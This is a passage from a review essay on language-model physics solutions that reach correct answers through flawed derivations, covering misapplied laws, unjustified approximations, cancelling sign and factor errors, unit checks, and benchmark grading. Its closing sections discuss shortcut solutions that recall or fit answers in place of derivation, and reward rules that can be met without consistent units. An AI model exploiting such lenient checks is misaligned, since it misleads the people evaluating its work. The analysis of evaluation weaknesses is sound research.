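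A correct published result can also be misapplied. In a problem about the spectral action, which builds a physical theory from the eigenvalues of an operator, three of the four attempts took an extra minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. Ansari and colleagues note that the paper is correct but its sign does not apply to the quantity in the problem. If the problem had asked only for a magnitude, the final answer might not have revealed the mistake.

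Ansari and colleagues list separately a closely related failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion that holds for only some of the cases the question allows. In a problem about electrons on a lattice, the claim that the system is a superconductor was accepted in all four attempts. But the question allowed the hopping strength t, which controls how easily electrons move between sites, to be zero. At t = 0 the electrons can still form pairs, but they cannot move between sites, so the system cannot superconduct. The oversight would not have been exposed if the question had excluded t = 0.

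Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, give an elementary example of the same failure. The problem asks for the radius of a circle around which a particle moves counterclockwise at constant speed. The particle's acceleration is (6, 4) m/s² at one moment and (4, −6) m/s² three seconds later, before it has completed a full turn. The two accelerations are perpendicular, so the particle has made either a quarter or three quarters of a turn. OpenAI's o3-mini considered only the quarter turn, which gives a radius of about 26 m. The directions show that the particle made three quarters of a turn, so the radius is about 2.9 m. If the second acceleration had been (−4, 6) m/s², the quarter turn would have been correct, and the model would have reached the right answer despite not considering the alternative.

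Claude Opus 4.6 overlooked the conservation of angular momentum in another example from Xu and colleagues. The problem asked whether each of two countries could launch an unpowered satellite that never leaves that country's range of latitudes. One country lies between 20°N and 50°N, and the other between 15°N and 10°S. The model answered yes for both. For the northern country, it assumed that an orbit can stay inside such a band.

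Gravity pulls the satellite towards the Earth's centre and so exerts no torque about that point. The satellite's angular momentum therefore keeps a fixed direction, and its orbit stays in a plane through the centre. Every such plane crosses the equator, so the satellite cannot stay above the northern country's latitudes. The other country lies on the equator, so the answer for it was correct. Someone who wrongly believed that a satellite can stay above any band of latitudes would also get the equatorial country right, so the mistake shows only in the answer for the northern one.

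### Evidence on how common this is

No study appears to have measured how often a model misapplies a law and still gets the correct answer. The two cases this section mainly relies on do not involve energy, momentum or angular momentum. The cylinder and collision examples show how such a flaw could go undetected when only the final answer is checked, but not how often current models make those particular mistakes.

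Studies of wrong answers suggest that choosing the wrong principle is a common problem on hard tasks. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent *Physical Review Letters* papers into research tasks and classified the errors of six models. For most models, an unsuitable choice of theory or formula accounted for roughly 45% to 55% of errors, including 47% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models often relied on a theory that only partly fit the problem, especially in condensed matter physics. The theory-or-formula category includes more than laws applied outside their conditions, and the analysis covers only wrong answers.

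A little evidence suggests that surface features of a problem can prompt a model to choose a conservation law. In *Atomic Learning Objectives Labeling*, a 2024 study, GPT-4o labelled physics problems with the ideas they test. It chose momentum conservation for one problem that asked only for the size of a momentum. A human expert noted that the wording resembled that of conservation problems, but also thought that some of the labels might be defensible. For another problem, GPT-4o chose conservation of mechanical energy where the expert had chosen work and kinetic energy, but on review the expert admitted to overlooking a change in gravitational potential energy. Because GPT-4o is now an old model and was labelling problems rather than solving them, these results are at most a hint about how models come to misapply conservation laws in solutions.

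Researchers have mostly checked only the final answers in the existing solutions that are most likely to contain errors like the one about the cylinder. Bralin and Rebello gave o3-mini 408 problems from a standard introductory textbook, five times each, and counted a problem as solved only if all five answers were correct. The model solved 11 of 12 problems on potential energy and energy conservation, all 22 on the centre of mass and linear momentum, and all 18 on rolling, torque and angular momentum. A human expert compared the final answers with the textbook's and examined the reasoning only for problems that the model had not solved. The study therefore did not assess the reasoning in the 255 correct solutions to the 51 solved problems in these three chapters. A physicist could record each law used in those solutions, the stated reason for using it, and whether that reason was true.

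## Approximations made without justification

Whether an approximation is acceptable depends on how much it changes the quantity being calculated. Replacing sin θ with θ, for example, introduces an error that can be negligible in one problem and too large in another. A model that never considers this error can still reach the correct answer, mostly because common approximations work well in the problems people usually set.

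### A test of justification

A trace justifies an approximation if it names the dropped term, estimates its size, and shows that this size is small enough for the question. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) formalizes this idea as a record that lists the full model, the neglected terms, the number that controls their size, the quantity to be calculated, and the largest acceptable error. The paper reports no results for language models, but its physics examples have exact solutions, so the true error of each approximation is easy to check.

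In one example, two electrons share two sites. An electron hops between the sites with strength t, and having both electrons on the same site adds an energy U. Their spins can combine into a singlet or a triplet, whose energies differ by J. When t is much smaller than U, J ≈ 4t²/U. Expanding the exact result, J = ½(√(U² + 16t²) − U), gives −16t⁴/U³ as the next term. The size of this term relative to the first is 4(t/U)², or 4% at t/U = 0.1, close to the true error of 3.9%. A trace that includes this estimate justifies the approximation for a 5% tolerance, but not for 1%. At t/U = 0.3, the error is 28%.

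This is a case of perturbation theory, which starts from a solvable problem and adds a small correction. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the general condition that the coupling between two states must be much smaller than the difference between their energies, which here means 2t ≪ U. They warn that a model may apply the formula without checking or stating this condition, and may fall back on textbook approximations such as the ideal gas law. This warning is informed opinion from a position paper, which does not measure how often models make these errors.

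The same approximation can pass for one quantity and fail for another. If a question asks what power of t the gap J follows for small changes in t, the approximation gives 2, but the exact value at t/U = 0.1 is 1.93. Nee and colleagues allow an absolute error of 0.05 in this exponent, so the approximation fails because it is off by 0.072. A benchmark that applied a 5% relative tolerance to every quantity would accept it, since 0.072 is only 3.7% of 1.93. The absolute limit seems more sensible for a number that always lies between 1 and 2.

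Their other main example is a mass m released from rest on a heavily damped spring with stiffness k and damping γ. The usual approximation ignores the mass. At mk/γ² = 0.05, the approximate position is never off by more than about 4% of the starting displacement. But the approximate velocity is largest at the moment of release, when the true velocity is zero. A smaller mass shortens the time during which the velocity is wrong but does not reduce the initial error. A trace that ignores the mass will therefore give nearly correct positions but the wrong starting velocity, however strong the damping.

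Nee and colleagues also distinguish between an error that is small and one that the solver has shown to be small. For the spring at mk/γ² = 0.05, their general bound guarantees only that the error in position is at most 9.5%. The true error is within a 5% tolerance, but the bound alone does not show this. Many correct traces probably also rely on approximations whose errors are small but not shown to be small, and these traces give no bound at all.

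### The pendulum

A pendulum of length L obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical and g the acceleration of gravity. Replacing sin θ with θ gives the familiar period T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which does not depend on how far the pendulum swings. For a pendulum released from rest at an angle θ₀, in radians, the true period is

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

Now take an invented trace for a pendulum with L = 1.00 m:

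1. A pendulum is a harmonic oscillator, so T = 2π√(L/g).
2. With g = 9.81 m/s², T = 2.01 s.

The amplitude θ₀ never appears in the trace. If the next question is about the speed at the lowest point, the same small-angle approximation gives θ₀√(gL), while the exact speed is 2√(gL) sin(θ₀/2).

| Amplitude | True period | Period too short by | Period passes 5%? | Speed too high by | Speed passes 5%? |
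|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.02 s | 0.8% | Yes | 0.5% | Yes |
| 40° | 2.07 s | 3.0% | Yes | 2.1% | Yes |
| 50° | 2.11 s | 4.7% | Yes | 3.2% | Yes |
| 60° | 2.15 s | 6.8% | No | 4.7% | Yes |
| 90° | 2.37 s | 15.3% | No | 11.1% | No |

The answer for the period stops passing at about 51°. The trace takes the same two unjustified steps in every row, so whether it gets credit depends on the angle in the question. At 60°, the approximation gives a failing answer for the period but a passing one for the speed.

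A larger amplitude would expose the missing check, as would a tolerance of 0.5%, which is tight enough to reject the answer at 20°. Asking for the correction itself is more reliable. For example, a pendulum clock that keeps time with very small swings loses about 11 minutes a day if its amplitude is 20° instead. A model that ignores the amplitude will answer that the clock loses no time, which is wrong under any reasonable tolerance.

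### When a small error is not the explanation

An unjustified approximation can also go undetected when the neglected term does not affect the requested result. Suppose a question asks how a pendulum's period changes if its length is quadrupled and it swings through the same angle. The period doubles at any amplitude, because the factor containing the amplitude θ₀ cancels in the ratio. A trace that uses the small-angle formula at 90° therefore gets exactly 2, and a tighter tolerance would not expose the error. Asking how the period changes when the amplitude grows from 20° to 60° would expose it, since the correct answer is an increase of 6.5% and the small-angle formula gives no change.

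The reference solution may also make the same approximation. If it uses the small-angle formula for the 60° question, the reference answer is 2.01 s. The careless trace then matches it exactly, while a solver who calculates the true period of 2.15 s gets no credit because that answer is 7% away from the reference.

Ansari and colleagues found a similar case in UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate problems. A particle moves under a restoring force and a resistive force −rẋ, and r₀ is the critical damping, the smallest value of r that prevents oscillation. The task is to decide whether some starting conditions let the particle return to equilibrium faster with r below r₀ than with r = r₀. The reference answer was no, matching the textbook summary that critical damping is fastest. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes and was marked wrong.

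The physicist who reviewed the case agreed with the model, because critical damping gives the fastest decay without overshooting, and the question had not ruled out overshooting. A particle released from rest at critical damping approaches equilibrium but never reaches it, while a very lightly damped particle reaches it after about a quarter of an oscillation and swings past. A solution that repeated the textbook summary but left out the condition about overshooting would have been marked correct.

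One problem from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a thermally isolated polymer, a chain of n links of length ℓ whose ends are a distance x apart. The reference answer, 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where E(0) is the kinetic energy at x = 0, is sound but keeps only the leading term. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same expression multiplied by exp(3x²/2n²ℓ²), with a note that this factor approaches 1 for very small x. The automatic grader rejected the answer, but the physicists overruled the grader because the question concerned small x.

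The longer formula is only partly more careful. It assumes that the force at a fixed temperature is proportional to x, but the standard formula for such a chain has a correction to that rule of order x²/(nℓ)², the same order as the correction from the exponential. When x is a fifth of the chain's full length, the exponential adds about 6%, and the omitted correction would add about another 2%. Naming the neglected terms would have shown that the longer formula includes only one of the two corrections.

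Using language models as graders can make the dependence on the reference worse. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models sometimes denied credit for answers that were only approximately equal to the expected one. When given a deliberately altered reference solution, all five also rejected some correct derivations because the results did not match it. The altered solutions did not contain unjustified approximations, but a grader that relies on the reference would presumably make the same mistake with an approximate one.

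### Cases that the question allowed and the model left out

The wrong answers that Ansari and colleagues group under overlooked cases come from a similar habit. One is the superconductivity problem, where the model overlooked the case of zero hopping. The other is a CritPt problem about particles that interact with light. The parameters describing that interaction can be complex numbers, which have a phase as well as a size, but all four attempts left out the phases. One attempt said it was taking the parameters to be real but didn't estimate the effect of doing so. The effect was large, because the missing contributions can change the sign of the predicted coupling and the places where it vanishes.

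A simplified version shows how this error could go unnoticed with a different question. Suppose two parameters have sizes a and b, their phases differ by φ, and the coupling is 2ab cos φ. A model that assumes real, positive parameters gets 2ab. This is correct if the parameters are given as real and positive, since then φ = 0, or if any phase is allowed and the question is only about the coupling's maximum strength. It is wrong if the question is where the coupling vanishes, because 2ab is zero only when a or b is zero, so the model misses the zero at φ = 90°.

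The questions exposed both failures by covering unusual values as well as ordinary ones. Ansari and colleagues call the pattern recurring but do not count how many of their 45 hard questions show it.

Problem writers can deliberately test whether a solver checks that an approximation is valid. Zhang and colleagues include 43 problems that change a condition in a published derivation, so the solver has to check which of the original results still apply. One concerns a matrix with four eigenvalues. A standard limit describes what happens when two of them merge and the other two stay well away. In the problem, all four merge at once, and quantities that stay finite in the standard limit grow without bound. The question includes a warning not to assume that the standard limit still holds, which is fair but makes the problem somewhat easier.

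Without tools, Qwen3.7-Max completely solved 19% of these changed problems and 52% of the problems that ask for published results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 74% of the changed problems and 68% of the others. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems, but it doesn't suggest that changed conditions are a particular weakness of the strongest model.

### What graders should require

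Researchers disagree about whether an unjustified approximation is a flaw. The disagreement matters because a statement can be unjustified without being false, as in the pendulum example.

| Statement in the trace | Amplitude | Period passes 5%? | False? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The next term is θ₀²/16, which is under 1%" | 20° | Yes | No | Yes |
| "For small swings, T ≈ 2π√(L/g)" | 20° | Yes | No | No, it has no estimate |
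| "The error here is below 1%" | 40° | Yes | Yes, it is 3% | No |
| "The period never depends on the amplitude" | 40° | Yes | Yes | No |

Yeadon and colleagues would count only the last two rows as errors, because their rubric excuses plausible claims that lack support. Ordinary practice in physics supports this leniency. Chung and colleagues note that theoretical physicists often leave a formula's range of validity implicit and don't state the size of the error. Readers take the next term in the expansion as the likely error, and often no exact calculation exists for comparison. A grader who always required an explicit error estimate would fail a good deal of published work.

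Ren and colleagues are stricter, because they want to know whether the solution did what the problem was testing. They count a trace as a shortcut if it silently drops a stated condition and solves a simpler problem. They accept an approximation if the trace states and justifies it and the task permits it. By this standard, the second row is acceptable in an exercise on simple pendulums, but probably not in a problem about the effect of a finite swing.

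Zhang and colleagues also penalize gaps, and they require the solution to address the conditions under which its formulas apply. This makes sense for research, where someone may reuse a formula with other numbers and needs to know when it stops working.

A strict rule is also easy to misapply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model Ren and colleagues used to look for shortcuts, flagged some standard approximations as replacements of the problem, although human experts had accepted them. In physics, the experts confirmed only 54% of the solutions it flagged. Standard approximations were one of several causes of the unconfirmed flags, and Ren and colleagues don't say how many they account for. A harmless approximation and an unstated change to the problem can read exactly alike, so telling them apart requires working out the size of the missing term.

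Ren and colleagues then added a rule that allows standard approximations and another that matches the expected rigour to the level of the problem. They also told the model graders that admitting to a skipped step does not excuse it. These rules come fairly close to the test above, which requires more than naming the dropped term. An estimate is most worth requiring when the term could plausibly matter. At an amplitude of 2° the pendulum formula is off by less than 0.01%, and no physicist would ask for a justification. At 40° the error takes up more than half of a 5% tolerance, so if a trace doesn't mention the error, its answer is within tolerance only by luck.

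### What the existing error counts leave out

No study appears to have asked physicists to grade derivations that reach correct answers and to record unjustified approximations separately from false ones. Most existing error categories either combine the two or cover only wrong answers.

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, has a category called "approximation misuse" for inappropriate idealizations. GPT-4o assigned the categories, and only to incorrect answers. *PhysMaster* (2025), which describes an AI system for physics research, puts unjustified assumptions in the same category as wrong physical laws. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* groups them with circular reasoning and invalid deductions. It also has a useful label, "minor", for errors that did not materially change the result, but a model assigned the labels and was given only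 solutions with wrong answers.

Of the physics shortcuts that Ren and colleagues' model graders found, 18.7% (about 26 solutions) fell into a category that includes replacing the problem without saying so. This figure can't be used as a rate of unjustified approximations, because the category also covers decisive results asserted without support, and some of the 26 solutions may have had wrong answers.

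Zhang and colleagues come closest to drawing this distinction, counting incomplete or unsupported arguments separately from conceptual errors such as a misused assumption. When models had tools, the number of parts that failed for lack of support fell from 74 to 50, while conceptual errors did not fall. However, the two settings also differed in other ways, including how much reasoning the models could do, and the counts cover far more than approximations. The same pattern is still plausible for approximations, because tools make it easy to calculate a dropped term, but only if the model has identified the omission.

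## Sign, factor and unit errors that leave the answer unchanged

Neglecting a small term usually shifts the answer slightly. Losing a factor of two or reversing a sign changes the step where it occurs much more, yet the final answer can still be exactly right. This can happen because a second error cancels the first for every input, or because a single error makes no difference at the numbers in the question. Testing the solution with different numbers will reveal the single error but not the cancelling pair.

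### Errors that cancel for every input

The pressure of a gas comes from molecules hitting the walls of its container. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. An invented trace finds the average force on the right-hand wall:

1. Each hit gives the wall an impulse mv.
2. The molecule crosses the box in a time L/v, so it hits this wall once every L/v.
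3. The average force is the impulse divided by the time between hits, F = mv ÷ (L/v) = mv²/L.
4. With N such molecules and a wall of area A, the pressure is P = Nmv²/(AL).

The force and the pressure are correct, but steps 1 and 2 are false. The molecule's velocity reverses from v to −v, so the impulse is 2mv. Before it hits the same wall again, the molecule must travel to the far wall and back, which takes 2L/v. The two missing factors of 2 cancel in step 3.

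Every quantity in the trace has the right units, and substituting values for m, v, L, A or N can't expose the mistake. Together, the two false steps accurately describe a different situation, in which each molecule sticks to the right-hand wall just as a replacement leaves the left-hand wall. The right-hand wall would then receive an impulse mv every L/v, and the average force would be the same.

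To expose the errors, a question has to depend on only one of them.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the trace's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, for any values | Nmv²/(AL) | Nmv²/(AL) |
| Impulse from one hit | 2mv | mv |
| Hits per second by one molecule on this wall | v/(2L) | v/L |
| Force from r balls per second that bounce straight back off a wall | 2mvr | mvr |
| Molecules per second that leak through a small hole of area a in the wall | Nva/(2AL) | Nva/(AL) |

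The question about the balls exposes the false impulse because it gives the rate of hits. The calculation therefore doesn't use the false time between hits, which cannot cancel the error in the impulse.

Yeadon and colleagues found a real pair of this kind among the seven numerical or algebraic errors that left a correct answer unchanged. It occurred in the two-sector problem from earlier, which asked for the higher central charge of a quantum theory called U(1)_{2N₁} × U(1)_{−2N₂}. Each sector contributes a Gauss sum, which is a sum of complex numbers of equal size but different phases. The higher central charge is the phase of the product of the two sums.

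The sign of each sum depends on a Jacobi symbol, written (a/n) for an odd positive number n, which is not a fraction despite the notation. When n is prime, the symbol is 0 if n divides a, +1 if n does not divide a but some perfect square leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, and −1 if no perfect square does. For other odd n, it is the product of the symbols for n's prime factors. For example, (2/7) = +1 because 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, while (2/3) = −1 because squares leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 3.

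The correct factor for a sector with number N is (4N/n). Jacobi symbols multiply, so (4N/n) = (2/n)²(N/n) = (N/n). The model instead used (2N/n), which equals (2/n)(N/n). The extra factor (2/n) is +1 or −1 because n is odd. Each of the two sectors contributes this factor once, and its square is 1, so the product of the two symbols is still (N₁N₂/n). If (2/3) had been an ordinary fraction, its square would have been 4/9 and the answer would have been wrong.

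In the simplest case, N₁ = N₂ = 1 with n = 3, the two sums are 1 − i and 1 + i, whose product is 2. The model's factor would turn them into −1 + i and −1 − i, whose product is also 2.

Two sign errors in the same product always cancel because there are only two signs, whereas an extra factor of 2 cancels only if another step loses a factor of 2. Accidental cancellation is therefore more likely for signs, but still uncommon. Suppose a derivation multiplies 20 quantities and has an independent 1% chance of getting each sign wrong. About 82% of such derivations contain no sign error, 17% end with the wrong sign, and 1.6%, about a tenth as many, contain sign errors that cancel.

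Real errors are often not independent, though. In the central-charge derivation, the model applied the same false rule to both sectors, so the second error was almost certain once it had made the first. Problems with two similar parts are therefore a natural place to look for cancelling errors.

### Errors that vanish at the given numbers

In an invented example, a model is asked how far a stone falls from rest in 1 s, with g = 9.8 m/s². It uses d = gt/2 and answers 4.9. The correct formula, d = gt²/2, gives 4.9 m. The model's formula gives the stone's average speed, 4.9 m/s, which must be multiplied by the time to get the distance. Omitting that step doesn't change the number because the time is 1 s.

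At t = 2 s, the trace's formula gives 9.8, but the correct distance is 19.6 m. With a 5% tolerance, the false formula passes only for times between about 0.95 and 1.05 s. That range is narrow, but it includes 1 s, and question writers like round numbers.

Other convenient values can hide errors in the same way, including errors that have the right units.

| False step | Value that hides it | Are the units wrong? | Value that exposes it |
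|---|---|---|---|
| gt/2 instead of gt²/2 | t = 1 s | Yes | t = 2 s |
| g cos θ instead of g sin θ on a frictionless slope | θ = 45° | No | θ = 30° |
| One body's mass instead of the other's | Equal masses | No | Unequal masses |
| An extra (2/n) in the sum for one sector | n = 7 | No | n = 3 |

The last row uses the same false factor as the central-charge derivation, but the question involves only one sector, so no second factor cancels it.

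Some checks ignore units in the final answer, so they would miss the falling-stone error. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model trained on olympiad problems, uses a prompt that requires the boxed answer to omit the unit. The training reward depends only on whether the answers match, so the value 4.9 would earn full credit. A check that includes units could also miss the error, because a model asked for a distance may simply write "m" after the number.

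Requiring a formula instead of a number is a better remedy. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) accepts only symbolic expressions as answers to its 500 problems and excludes decimal approximations. A model would then have to answer gt/2, which is visibly different from gt²/2. This format removes coincidences that depend on particular numbers, but the pressure formula would still pass.

Another remedy is to vary the inputs and check that the outputs respond as expected. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), a program runs this test on an executable version of the model's reasoning. Doubling the fall time should quadruple the distance, but gt/2 only doubles it. The cancelling errors in the pressure derivation would pass this test, because the force still quadruples when the speed doubles. The program also checks physical relations such as conservation laws, and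 a test that compared the impulse on the wall with the molecule's change in momentum would find the missing factor of 2.

Particle physicists often deliberately use units in which the speed of light c is 1, so that masses, momenta and energies can all be in GeV. A proton's rest energy is mc² = 0.938 GeV. Writing mc or mc³ instead gives the same number, as in the falling-stone trace at t = 1 s. In SI units, mc² is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ J, while mc is about 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ kg m/s, so the two are easy to tell apart. Writing the rest energy as just m is not an error in units with c = 1, because the convention is to omit powers of c. It becomes an error if the trace later converts back to SI units and restores the wrong power.

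Setting c = 1 also makes units less useful for checking equations. Speeds become pure numbers, so a unit check no longer detects ½mv³ written in place of ½mv², even though their numerical values still differ.

In Chung and colleagues' theoretical physics problems, the model has to give its answer as a Python function. Some prompts set c and Planck's constant ħ to 1, while others make the constants inputs to the function. The second format lets a grader run the function with c = 2 and detect a wrong power of c.

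### Dimensional analysis as a check on steps

Dimensional analysis tests whether the two sides of an equation have the same units. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the buoyant force on a submerged body, F = ρgV, where ρ is the density of the fluid and V the volume it displaces. Replacing each symbol on the right with its unit gives (kg/m³)(m/s²)(m³) = kg m/s², which is a newton, so the equation passes. Quantities that are added must also have the same units, and an exponent must be a pure number.

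For the falling stone, gt/2 has units of (m/s²)(s) = m/s, so it cannot be a distance. This check uses no numerical values, so it reveals the mistake even at t = 1 s. The number 4.9 was right only because time was in seconds. In minutes, t is 1/60 and g is 35,280 m/min², so gt/2 gives 294 while gt²/2 still gives 4.9 m.

Consistent units are necessary for a correct equation but not sufficient. Hofmann and colleagues note that any formula of the form a√(l/g), where a is a pure number, has the right units for the period of a pendulum of length l. The impulse mv also passes a unit check, because the missing factor of 2 has no units. The check doesn't detect a reversed sign or the extra Jacobi symbol either. A law applied where it does not hold can also give an equation with consistent units. For instance, √(2gh) has units of speed, but it is the wrong speed for a cylinder that rolls without slipping.

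Testing a formula in a special case can reveal some of these errors, but only if the case is well chosen. Hofmann and colleagues use the example of a block sliding down a slope of angle α with friction coefficient μ. Its acceleration is g(sin α − μ cos α), which correctly becomes g on a vertical slope. If a trace has a plus sign instead of the minus, the vertical case still gives g, because cos 90° = 0 removes the friction term, so a solver who checked only that case would miss the error. Checking a flat surface would reveal it, because there the wrong formula implies that friction speeds up a moving block.

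Human solutions also contain steps with inconsistent units. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to look for errors in the official solutions to the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, an exam for pre-university students. One solution, for the thickness h of a liquid film, first derives h = 2σt²/(ρr²), where σ is the surface tension, ρ the liquid's density, and r/t the film's retraction speed. It then substitutes r = (2/√3)a²√(ρg/σ), where a is another length.

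The correct result is h = 3σ²t²/(2a⁴ρ²g), but the official solution prints h = (3t²/2a⁴)√(σ³/(ρ³g)). Squaring every part of r except the square root gives the printed formula. The right-hand side of that formula has no units, so it cannot be a thickness. The next line of the official solution still gives the correct numerical value, which its writers had calculated from the correct formula. A final-answer check would therefore accept a model solution that reproduced both lines.

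Programs can apply dimensional analysis if each step is machine-readable. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses each operation from a fixed list, names its inputs, and reports the result's value and unit. A program then repeats the operation and rejects the step if it gets a different value or unit. If the model multiplied g by t, halved the result and reported "4.9 m", the program would reject the step because the calculation gives m/s. But under this rule it would accept "4.9 m/s" as the value of a variable called "distance", because it checks the unit against the operation, not the variable's name.

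Zi and colleagues train a second model to catch errors that the program accepts. Their training examples include steps that use the initial velocity where the final velocity belongs, which is wrong physics even though the units match and the arithmetic is right. Exchanging the two velocities can even leave the final answer correct. Under constant acceleration, the distance travelled is (u + v)t/2, where u is the initial velocity and v the final velocity, and this is the same when u and v are exchanged. The acceleration, (v − u)/t, changes sign, so the same mistake would give a wrong answer to a question about acceleration.

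Some automatic checks test whether a solution includes recognizable units without comparing the units on the two sides of an equation. The training method in *Physics-R1* (2026) includes a "dimension" reward of 0.15, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A solution earns the dimension reward if it contains at least one number with a unit and if SymPy, the algebra software, can interpret every unit that the program extracts. "The distance is 4.9 m/s" would satisfy this rule because m/s is a valid unit, even though it measures speed. This part of the reward encourages a model to include units but gives it no reason to make them consistent.

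### What studies have measured

No study appears to have counted steps with inconsistent units in derivations that reach correct answers. The available figures come from solutions with wrong answers or from experiments in which researchers altered a step.

*CMPhysBench* reports that unit errors made up under 2% of the errors in incorrect solutions to condensed matter problems. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a separate category for inconsistent notation also included misused units. Like other figures from incorrect solutions, this one is a poor guide to how often unit errors occur in solutions with correct answers.

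Qiu and colleagues tested whether models notice a false step in a partial solution, using a problem about the atmosphere of Mars. The problem asks for the temperature T at height h, given the density at each height. The solution requires the acceleration of gravity, GM/(R + h)², where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. The researchers altered the denominator in several ways and asked each model to continue the partial solution. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the correct final answer.

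| Denominator in the partial solution | Units | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R + h)², unaltered | Right | 100 | 98 | 89 | 93 |
| R + h | Wrong | 93 | 64 | 55 | 0 |
| (R − h)² | Right | 95 | 39 | 70 | 97 |
| R − h | Wrong | 100 | 99 | 72 | 73 |
| R² | Right | 78 | 37 | 34 | 0 |
| R | Wrong | 95 | 78 | 54 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered more often from errors that dimensional analysis can detect. It recovered in 64% to 99% of attempts when the error made the units wrong, but in only 37% to 39% when the units were still right. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its use of dimensional analysis and limiting cases in place of an understanding of the physics. The other models fit this pattern less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did slightly better with the reversed sign, which keeps the units right, than with the missing square, which makes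 them wrong. All these results come from a single problem and from models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

The altered steps would also change the final answer if the model continued from them correctly. The right answer is T = μGM/(nR₀(R + h)), where μ is the molar mass of the gas, R₀ the gas constant and n a number that describes how the density falls with height. Dropping the square from (R + h)² gives μGM/((n − 1)R₀), which doesn't depend on height and has units of kelvin times metres. Replacing (R + h)² with R² gives a temperature that has the right units but rises with height instead of falling. The experiment therefore measures recovery from errors that would otherwise produce a wrong answer.

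Reaching the right answer does not show that the model detected the false step. DeepSeek-V3 reached it in 97% of attempts after the reversed sign, slightly more than after the correct partial solution. It may have detected the error, or it may have written the familiar R + h in the next line without comment. In the second case, the partial solution and its continuation would together form a flawed correct trace. The percentages don't separate these cases because they count only correct final answers. Qiu and colleagues did, however, also record whether a model detected the error or carried it forward.

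The closest evidence on sign errors comes from mathematics. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) classifies sign errors by language models and reports that they persist in current frontier systems. In calculations with 3 × 3 matrices, 75.8% of the sign errors involved multiplication with signs, such as writing (−3) × 5 as 15 or −(−4) as −4. Others were silent flips, in which a sign changes in a step with no working shown. Silent flips were the most common type in the study's examples from integration by parts.

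One of these examples expands x²eˣ − 2(xeˣ − eˣ), the integral of x²eˣ, and writes the last term as −2eˣ instead of +2eˣ. Between 0 and 1 the integral should be about 0.72, but the incorrect version gives about −6.15, which is impossible because x²eˣ is never negative. A silent sign flip is harder for a grader to explain because the trace contains no working to point to, and two silent flips in the same product would cancel and leave the answer unchanged.

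Calculation tools seem to reduce errors of this general kind. On the theoretical physics problems of Zhang and colleagues, which change or extend published results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nine parts because of calculation errors without tools and two with them. These errors include mistakes in signs, algebra and counting cases. But a failed part that also contained a conceptual error was counted only as conceptual, so the counts could miss some sign errors even among the wrong answers.

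### A recurring sign error that does not cancel

Huang's study of the 2025 Physics Olympiad includes a sign error that nothing compensated for. Huang built an agent, a program that calls Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview several times for each part of a problem, and ran it five times on the theory exam. Human graders gave every final solution full marks. The exam was already public when the model came out, so the model may have seen it in training, but the raw solutions behind those final answers still contained errors.

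In one part, the model had to find the tension force on a mass displaced by a distance X. The force is proportional to X and points away from the origin, so it drives the mass further out. In 5 of 20 raw solutions, the model added a minus sign, which made the force pull the mass back. The next part starts from the same result, and although the model had the correct formula, it introduced a minus sign while copying it in another 5 of 20 raw solutions. Huang saw a lost numerical factor only once, also during copying.

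Huang suspects that a model may have learned in training to expect the minus sign, because forces proportional to displacement are usually restoring forces, like that of a spring. This is plausible, although the study does not test it. Dimensional analysis would not have detected the error, because the units are the same with either sign.

The agent found the sign error by comparing solutions. It generated four raw solutions to each part of the problem and combined them in pairs, asking the model each time to identify errors and write a correct solution. It then combined the two results in the same way. Whenever two solutions disagreed on the sign, the model chose the right one. If each raw solution has an independent 25% chance of the wrong sign, all four will be wrong about 0.4% of the time, and only then would there be no disagreement to reveal the error.

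Comparing solutions would be much less useful for the pressure derivation. A solution with the false impulse and one with the correct impulse both arrive at mv²/L, so the model would have to compare their intermediate steps to find the disagreement.

A different question could also have hidden the Olympiad error. The sign doesn't affect the size of the force or, if no other force acts, the characteristic time √(M/k), where M is the mass and k is the size of the force per unit displacement. A solution with the wrong sign would therefore still give the right answer to a question that asked only for the time. It would give the wrong answer to a question about where the mass goes, because the displacement grows exponentially on that timescale with the correct sign, but the mass oscillates with the wrong one.

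## Answers recalled or fitted instead of derived

A model can reach a correct answer without deriving it, by recalling the result or by adjusting a formula until it matches a known value. Checking each line can catch a wrong sign or a missing factor, but it may not reveal a missing derivation, because every line can be true. How much the omission matters depends on what the problem was testing.

### What counts as a shortcut

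Ren and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability the problem tests with a method that experts would not accept as using that ability. Experts may accept several methods for the same problem, so a solution can differ from the reference solution without being a shortcut.

They decide individual cases with three questions:

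- Does the suspicious step replace something the problem is testing? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
- Does the method avoid the tested ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

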